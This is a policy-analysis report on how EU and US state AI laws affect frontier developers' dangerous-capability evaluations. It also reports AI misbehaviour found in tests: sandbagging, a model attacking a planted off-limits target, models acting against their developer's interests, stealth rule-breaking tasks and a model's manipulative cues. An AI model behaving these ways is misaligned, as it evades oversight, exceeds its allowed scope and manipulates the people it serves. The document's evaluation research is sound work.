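# Have Risk-Assessment Laws Changed How Frontier AI Developers Evaluate Their Models?

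## The duties, the dates they took effect and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Before releasing a new model, they usually run model evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Some of these tests look for severe dangers, such as whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers began this testing largely by choice, and several wrote their own rules for it before legal duties took effect. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. New York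 and Illinois have passed similar statutes that start to apply in 2027.

Developers were already testing their models before these laws existed, so the existence of a test today is weak evidence that a law caused it. The wording and timing of each duty matter much more, as does who can see the results.

### What a model evaluation involves

In a cyberattack evaluation, for example, the team starts with a scenario, such as a criminal group of modest skill trying to break into company networks. It builds tasks that represent parts of that scenario, such as attacking a simulated network with a hidden flaw, and has the model attempt them. The team counts the model's successes, often compares them with human experts' results, and checks whether the score crosses a threshold the developer set beforehand. If it does, the developer should respond with stronger safeguards, a narrower release, or no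 release.

Other methods suit other risks. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the model's safeguards to obtain forbidden help. In a human uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

A low score on an evaluation is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a clumsy prompt, too few attempts or no tools. The model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) and computing power to bring out the most a model can do. A law that requires developers to "evaluate" their models but sets no rule on elicitation therefore gives them a lot of discretion over how thoroughly they test.

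Most of the public evidence comes from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing document that sets out which risks a developer tests for, which thresholds matter and what happens when a model crosses one. A model report covers the tests and risks of a single model, and developers usually call the public version a system card or model card. The EU's "Model Report", which is capitalised, is a separate document filed with a regulator and may contain far more than the public one about the same model.

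### The European Union: a short article and a long Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, the article covers any company that has used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, grants a waiver.

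Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, which they must document. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and intrusion. The article does not list specific tests, set a minimum testing time or require an outside tester.

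Those details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and which companies can choose to sign. Its Safety and Security chapter offers a recognised way to meet Article 55, although signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has the same evaluation commitments as a full signatory. Meta declined to sign, but it is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which a company in Meta's position should explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may face more requests for information and access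 to its models.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only a year later, on 2 August 2026. Those powers include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Signatories must assess four specified risks for every model the chapter covers:

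- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

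They must also search for further systemic risks, working from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. During development, they run lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points that each developer sets in its framework.

The chapter's rules on quality are much stricter than the article they elaborate. An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning that its results are accurate within the test, which requires, for instance, enough samples and no test answers in the training data. It also needs external validity, meaning that its results are some guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and others must be able to reproduce it. Developers must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the European Commission's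 glossary defines as going beyond ordinary best practice, and that reduce both under-elicitation and deception by the model. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested, and the conditions in which customers will use it. A developer that plans to sell a model with a web browser and a code interpreter, for example, cannot test it without them.

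Evaluation teams need adequate access, information, time, staff and computing power. Access may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a hard minimum, and a developer could defend a shorter period for a routine test.

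Independent external evaluators must test the model too, in addition to the company's own teams. To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The developer can do without one in two cases:

- The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. For this the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, find benchmark scores no higher than the reference model's (minor, harmless gains aside), and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.
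- The developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A new flagship model will seldom qualify for the first exemption, because developers usually release such models for their higher scores. The exemption for a failed search gives the developer more discretion, because it makes the initial judgment about who is qualified. A developer using either exemption must justify to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluator. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its least safeguarded version, though similarly safe models are again exempt.

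All of this goes into the Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version at once. The report must contain the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, every evaluation result relevant to understanding those risks, and a description of how testers elicited and scored the model's performance. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. A signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

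The public gets much less than the AI Office, which can see the raw material of an evaluation. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Outside readers may therefore see only a brief description of an evaluation, or nothing at all.

### California: publish a framework and keep to it

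SB 53, by contrast, specifies little about how to test and a good deal about what to publish. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The range of risks covered is narrower than in Europe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Kodama and Chen list four routes to such an incident, none of which is harmful manipulation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault,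 extortion or theft if a person did it; and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, how it uses third parties to assess risk and how it protects unreleased models. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, but SB 53 makes the framework legally enforceable. Since the start of 2026, a company that breaks its own framework has risked a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, rather than just embarrassment. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

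Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains these items is enough. The clause does not require outside testing, so a company that invited no outside evaluator can comply by saying that it invited none.

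Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This requirement covers models the public may not know about, since a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before release, when no transparency report is due. California exempts the summaries from its public records law.

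### New York and Illinois: similar duties, later dates

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's law in its thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk, and its requirements for a published framework, a report at release and confidential summaries on internal use.

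New York's amended RAISE Act differs slightly from California's law. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write further reporting rules. The Act contains no audit requirement. By November 2026, the attorney general had announced a dedicated enforcement unit and the Department of Financial Services had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

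In the findings in the same text, New York's lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good industry practice. They justified the statute on the ground that not all of these developers disclosed enough, or did so consistently. The lawmakers were codifying an existing practice and bringing the other developers up to it, so the effect of such a law is hard to spot at companies that were already ahead.

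*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces much of the rest of the Act to the California and New York statutes. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not apply until 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes.

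The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the audit terms in the version that the Senate sent to the House; LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as in New York, $1 million and $3 million.

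This is an audit of compliance, and the auditor does not have to test any model. The auditor would check whether the company ran the evaluations it promised in its framework, but has no express mandate to judge how good those evaluations were.

As of December 2026, neither state's statute is in force. A developer may be preparing for them, but nothing it did in 2025 or 2026 counts as compliance.

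### Agreements with government institutes

Two government bodies also test frontier models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both work under agreements with developers, and no statute requires a developer to make one.

A statutory duty binds a company without its consent, and a public authority can enforce it. A developer can decline to sign a voluntary agreement, or let one lapse, without committing an offence or owing a fine. Political pressure, government contracts or the wish to look responsible may make refusal difficult, but these are separate from statutory duties, so the resulting tests should not be credited to the AI Act or SB 53 by default.

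The definition of an independent external evaluator in the European Commission's Code does not exclude government institutes, so a developer might offer a test by UK AISI as part of its European compliance. SB 53 can require a developer to disclose an outside evaluation that it arranged voluntarily.

| Source | What it requires on evaluation | Start date | Enforcer | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
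| EU AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing; assessment of systemic risks | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | No publication duty in the article |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter (signatories only) | Four specified risks, rigour, strong elicitation, external evaluators with two exceptions, Model Report | Same as Article 55 | AI Office, when it supervises compliance with the Act | Summaries, only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk |
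| California SB 53 | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework; no prescribed tests | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | Framework; assessment summaries and results at release |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California, with more detail in the framework | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework; assessment summaries and results at release |
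| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, plus an annual compliance audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | State attorney general; the state emergency management agency receives filings | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Whatever the parties agree | Varies by agreement | None under the AI Act or the state statutes | Whatever the parties choose to release |

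### What only regulators receive

Much of the best evidence is not public. In Europe, this includes the full Model Report with its samples of model behaviour, the unredacted framework and the reports of serious incidents. In California, it includes the summaries on internal use and the incident reports. New York's law has the same exemptions, and Illinois also exempts the unredacted audit and the auditor's working papers. Annual state reports on safety incidents will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

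Even regulators each see only the filings they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help states compare the reports but would not give the public any more information.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders can underestimate or overestimate how much a developer's testing has changed. A developer might double its testing but describe the extra work only to the AI Office, leaving its system cards unchanged. It might also publish a system card twice as long without running any new tests.

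### Changes on paper and changes in conduct

A developer can change on paper, by revising what it says it does or will do, or in conduct, by changing the tests it runs, the access it gives outsiders or its release decisions.

A developer can add to its safety framework without changing any of its tests. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the use of third parties, so a developer might write, to take an invented example, "Where appropriate, we draw on qualified third parties when assessing catastrophic risk." A company that already worked with outside testers would carry on as before, and one that had never used any could decide that it had not yet been appropriate to do so.

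Changes on paper can still matter later. If the developer had written that two outside teams would each test every new model for 20 business days, a shorter test would expose it to a penalty in California. But that penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to use vaguer wording, so a law that makes promises binding may lead to fewer precise promises. Finding out whether that has happened requires examining the frameworks themselves.

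A law's effect on developers' conduct is easiest to detect when the law requires something that the other laws do not and that developers were not already doing voluntarily. The Code requires testing for harmful manipulation and the three state statutes do not, so if a developer began such tests only after August 2025, that would suggest the Code influenced it. Testing for biological weapons risks is less informative, because developers did it before 2025 and all of these laws cover the risk.

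## Which risks developers test for

When the EU duties began in August 2025, most of what the Code asks for already resembled practices that some developers said they followed. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. For the majority of the draft's safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not judge whether anyone complied, and a matching passage does not prove that a company ran a matching test. Still, the list of risks that developers test for is very unlikely to have come from the Code.

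The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the broadest catalogue of current tests, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. It covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.1, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) add detail. The record of earlier tests is clearest for Google DeepMind, whose report also includes scores for its older Gemini 2.5 models.

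| Risk | Before August 2025 | Late 2025 and 2026 | Named in | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Established: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold | All five developers test for it | Code and SB 53 | Conduct: harder tests at OpenAI |
| Cyber | Established: Google DeepMind used a set of 50 hacking challenges | All five test for it; three have moved to multi-stage attacks or real software | Code and SB 53 | Conduct: much harder tests |
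| Loss of control | Exploratory tests of stealth and self-awareness at Google DeepMind | All five test for deception, sabotage or both | Code and SB 53 | Conduct at OpenAI; partly on paper at xAI |
| AI research ability | Google DeepMind has scores for its Gemini 2.5 models | Four test for it; xAI reports no test | Neither names it as a separate risk | Little visible change |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI tested persuasion in 2024 and dropped the category in April 2025 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI test for it; no dedicated test for GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark | Code only | Conduct at Google DeepMind; on paper at OpenAI |

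### Biological and chemical weapons

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025, one day before the EU duties began. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is set below a more serious threshold to give early warning. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored higher on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but stayed below the alert threshold. The company was testing for the same risk, but between the two releases it had changed what counted as a warning. Its revised framework weighs the extra harm a model would cause in the real world, whereas the earlier version looked mainly at capability.

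OpenAI has changed its tests for biological and chemical risk. Its Preparedness Framework sets two levels for this risk. A model at the High level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering process without people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI kept four tests for High but warned that two of them may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them. For Critical, it retired two of its three tests and added three that use unpublished laboratory data. In one new test, the model must predict how readily three little-known bat coronaviruses enter cells through 35 mammalian versions of a receptor protein.

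One of the retired tests was flawed because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true", from which some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one of the five candidate answers was right. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four High tests, after an adjustment for refusals, and on none of the four current Critical tests. OpenAI therefore treated it as High.

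OpenAI made these changes to better measure a risk it already tested for. The depth of testing also varies greatly between companies that face the same law. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, according to the Future of Life Institute, and tested whether the model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. xAI relied on published multiple-choice question sets.

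The laws also have not made human uplift studies, the most expensive kind of test, routine. The Code lists them as one example of an evaluation method but does not require them. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the companies had run such a study on the flagship model it examined. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7, and Google DeepMind drew on an outside laboratory's trial of an older Gemini model.

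### Cyberattacks

Cyber tests have changed more than any others, mostly because models have become stronger. Google DeepMind's main set of hacking challenges includes 12 hard ones, such as writing an exploit for a known software flaw. Its Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google DeepMind had expected this improvement and worked with an outside partner on 13 harder challenges that simulate an entire attack, in which the model must scout a network, break in, map what it finds and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, which helped the company conclude that the model was still below its threshold for serious cyber risk. The older challenges alone would have given little evidence of how far below the threshold it was, because it had solved nearly all of them.

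OpenAI also replaced its cybersecurity tests within months. It tested GPT-5.5 on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string, and on a benchmark called CVE-Bench. OpenAI had retired both as saturated by the time it assessed Astra. One replacement, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Because Astra might have learned about old flaws during training, OpenAI built another version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better than its predecessor on these too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

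The results affected the release. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI concluded while Astra was still in testing that it could not rule out Critical capability. The company then planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first. Its final assessment rated Astra Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level in cybersecurity.

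Anthropic reported that the newest models scored near the maximum on nearly all capture-the-flag hacking tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of the challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of these tests. Anthropic therefore had the model also try to turn crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and UK AISI had it attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network.

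xAI did not replace its test. xAI still uses Cybench, on which Grok 4 had solved 43 per cent of the challenges and Grok 4.20 solved 53 per cent, so the test can still separate its models. That is what one would expect if capability were driving the change. xAI's reasoning about the result is weak, though. It concluded that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase cyber risk because the model does not exceed the current frontier, which makes the safety standard depend on how dangerous competitors' models already are.

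The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, which would also give a signatory a reason to replace a saturated test. But a developer that bases its safeguards on a capability threshold needs a test that can show whether a model has reached it, regardless of the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cited saturation, or the prospect of it, when explaining their new tests.

### Loss of control

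Google DeepMind's tests for this risk come from a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues. Some measure stealth. In one, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets if it breaks the rules without getting caught. Others measure situational awareness, such as whether a model can detect that its settings limit the length of its answers and change them. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness, similar to the Gemini 2.5 models' results. Google DeepMind calls this work exploratory and does not tie the results to explicit rules on what risk it will accept.

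OpenAI created some of its newest tests after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in which very difficult problems from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym played a central part. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an easier target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test equipment. At maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of attempts. OpenAI cautioned that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in other settings. The company also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious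 misbehaviour as its predecessor.

The law gave OpenAI a reason to test for loss of control, but OpenAI built this particular test when it did because of the incident.

xAI's changes are partly a matter of labels. For Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found two tests in this area, which xAI had filed under "concerning propensities". One was MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and the other measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the Grok 4.20 card of April 2026, both tests appear under "Loss of Control Risk", and xAI's headings now cover the Code's four specified risks in nearly the same words. Lying and flattery bear only loosely on whether people can still direct or shut down a model.

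But xAI also reports new work, including an automated audit that puts the model in detailed scenarios and pressures it to misbehave. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4 per cent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 12 per cent for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. Outside evaluators also examined an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming.

### AI research ability and the gaps at xAI

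Four of the five developers test whether their models can do AI research, because they are concerned that a model able to automate such work could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to oversee it. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours, and Gemini 3 Pro scored far below the alert threshold on it. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 diagnose 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments and also tested it on 20 problems that had held up OpenAI's staff. Anthropic relies less on task scores. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic asked whether Claude models' capabilities had begun to improve twice as fast as before and whether Opus 4.7 could replace its senior researchers, and answered no to both.

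Developers test in detail how well their models can do AI research, although neither the Code's four specified risks nor SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions this ability. A regulator could argue that it falls under loss of control, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, treats self-improvement that way. Even so, developers do this testing without an explicit legal instruction, which suggests that they would test for some severe risks without any law.

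xAI has published no such test for either Grok 4.1 or Grok 4.20. This was the clearest omission in the Future of Life Institute's indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations, which tracks whether companies test for biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, self-improving AI, and deception or misaligned goals before release. One reviewer on the Institute's panel of seven outside experts described xAI's assessment as having "gaping holes", including the missing research data and weak elicitation. The Institute also found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to xAI's release decisions. If xAI's tests did find a dangerous capability, nothing in its published rules would say what had to happen next.

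The panel graded risk assessment as a whole, including outside testing and bug bounties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Two reviewers considered OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest, and one praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. Meta ran more evaluations than before but did not test for manipulation. One panelist criticised companies across the field for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and not explaining how they choose which risks to test.

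The Institute worked mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a survey, which xAI did not return. A missing entry therefore means that a company did not report a test, though it may still have run one. xAI's grade is also based on the Grok 4.1 card, although the Grok 4.20 card came out two months before the evidence cutoff. The newer card has a separate section on manipulation, but the gap on AI research remains.

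### Harmful manipulation

The best place to look for the Code's own influence is in testing for harmful manipulation, which the Code covers and SB 53 does not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both signatories of the Code, have changed how they handle this risk in opposite ways.

OpenAI was early to test its models for persuasion. Its 2024 report on the o1 model included MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. In April 2025, four months before the EU duties began, the company removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. Harmful manipulation then appeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which is both OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks,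 and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and it calls its approach "exploratory".

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, an audience and many weeks of posting, and a laboratory test captures little of that. OpenAI also publishes regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted. But monitoring starts too late to inform the decision to release a model, and the Code requires a full assessment before the model reaches the market. The Future of Life Institute found no manipulation test in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. The company may have told the AI Office more than it told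 the public, but the public record shows only that OpenAI changed its documents for GPT-5.5, not that it changed its tests.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the EU duties began. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional severe harm. Within two months, the company used the threshold in its tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

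The main test was a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The researchers measured how strongly participants held their opinions before and afterwards, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. They compared the groups using an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a change in the chatbot group by the odds in the flashcard group.

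On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind reported that the results did not come near its alert threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the highest odds ratio was 3.6 for both Gemini 3 Pro and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. As a hypothetical example, if 20 per cent of flashcard readers changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 per cent of chatbot users did.

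That effect is large for a result well below the alert threshold. The report's section on manipulation gives no number for the threshold, so readers cannot tell how persuasive a model would have to be before Google DeepMind acted. Signing a petition in an online study is also very different from the high-stakes settings in the company's definition.

An automated test measured how often Gemini 3 Pro tries to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds. A chatbot played a user with a decision to make, and Gemini 3 Pro gave it advice. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind saw no sign that this made the model more effective, and the company relies mainly on the study with human participants to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. Outside testers also ran about 75,000 prompts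 on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and their own classifier flagged few answers as overtly harmful.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any trick to get past its safeguards, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the extreme topics. This is consistent with the earlier findings, since a model may readily attempt persuasion without being unusually good at it. It also makes a new manipulation test weak evidence that a developer's model is safer. Google, which published the most elaborate test, had the model most willing to try, while OpenAI, which reported no such test for GPT-5.5, had models that mostly refused.

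Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, keeps harmful manipulation among its misuse risks. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory.

Anthropic tests its models for manipulation, although its safety framework sets no threshold for that risk. It tested a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained without the usual refusals in two simulated influence campaigns, one to suppress voting and one to polarise a country's politics, and varied how much the simulated platform resisted. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on both campaigns, but Anthropic judged that a person would still have to direct most of the steps. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives no start date for this kind of testing, so readers cannot tell from it whether the Code prompted Anthropic to begin.

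xAI uses MakeMeSay, the game from OpenAI's 2024 report. The attacking model has 15 turns to make the other model say a codeword that the attacker may not use itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini that does not reason before answering, compared with 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model this poor at such a simple game poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The inference holds only if the game calls on the same skills as changing a person's mind about politics or money, and xAI offers no evidence that it does. The heading "Harmful Manipulation" follows the Code, but the test is much older than the EU duties.

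Meta, which refused to sign the Code, reported no separate manipulation test for Muse Spark. Its cyber assessment did include tests of social engineering, which is tricking people into giving up access or information.

Three of the four signatories have published manipulation tests, and the only company that refused to sign has no dedicated one. This is consistent with the Code having influenced testing, though five companies make a small sample and OpenAI does not fit the pattern. The strongest case for influence is Google DeepMind. It introduced its threshold and tests soon after the duties began, and in its report on Gemini 3 Pro it describes its work as "systemic risk assessment", the AI Act's term. But the study's list of manipulative techniques comes from a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, so the research was under way before the Code existed. The most likely explanation is that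 the Code gave Google DeepMind a reason to turn existing research into a formal threshold and to test its flagship models against it. OpenAI faced the same requirement, with much the same freedom in how to meet it, and chose monitoring.

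## How developers draw out a model's capabilities

A developer can pick the right risk and a hard test and still get a misleadingly low score, because the score also depends on how testers run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reported that the perfect score depended on a special setup.

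ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup, more than the 62.7 per cent it reached in the standard setup at maximum effort.

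ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard setup, which lets it compare different companies' models on equal terms. But ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and a safety test has to measure what a user could get from the model. If scores on a hacking test varied as much with the setup, and a developer had set its alert threshold at 80 per cent, the same model would score below the threshold in one setup and far above it in the other.

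### Choices that raise or lower a score

Prompts and tools matter most for long tasks. Testers can put the model in a scaffold, software that lets it plan, run commands and check its own results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Davidson and others in which single techniques of this kind raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

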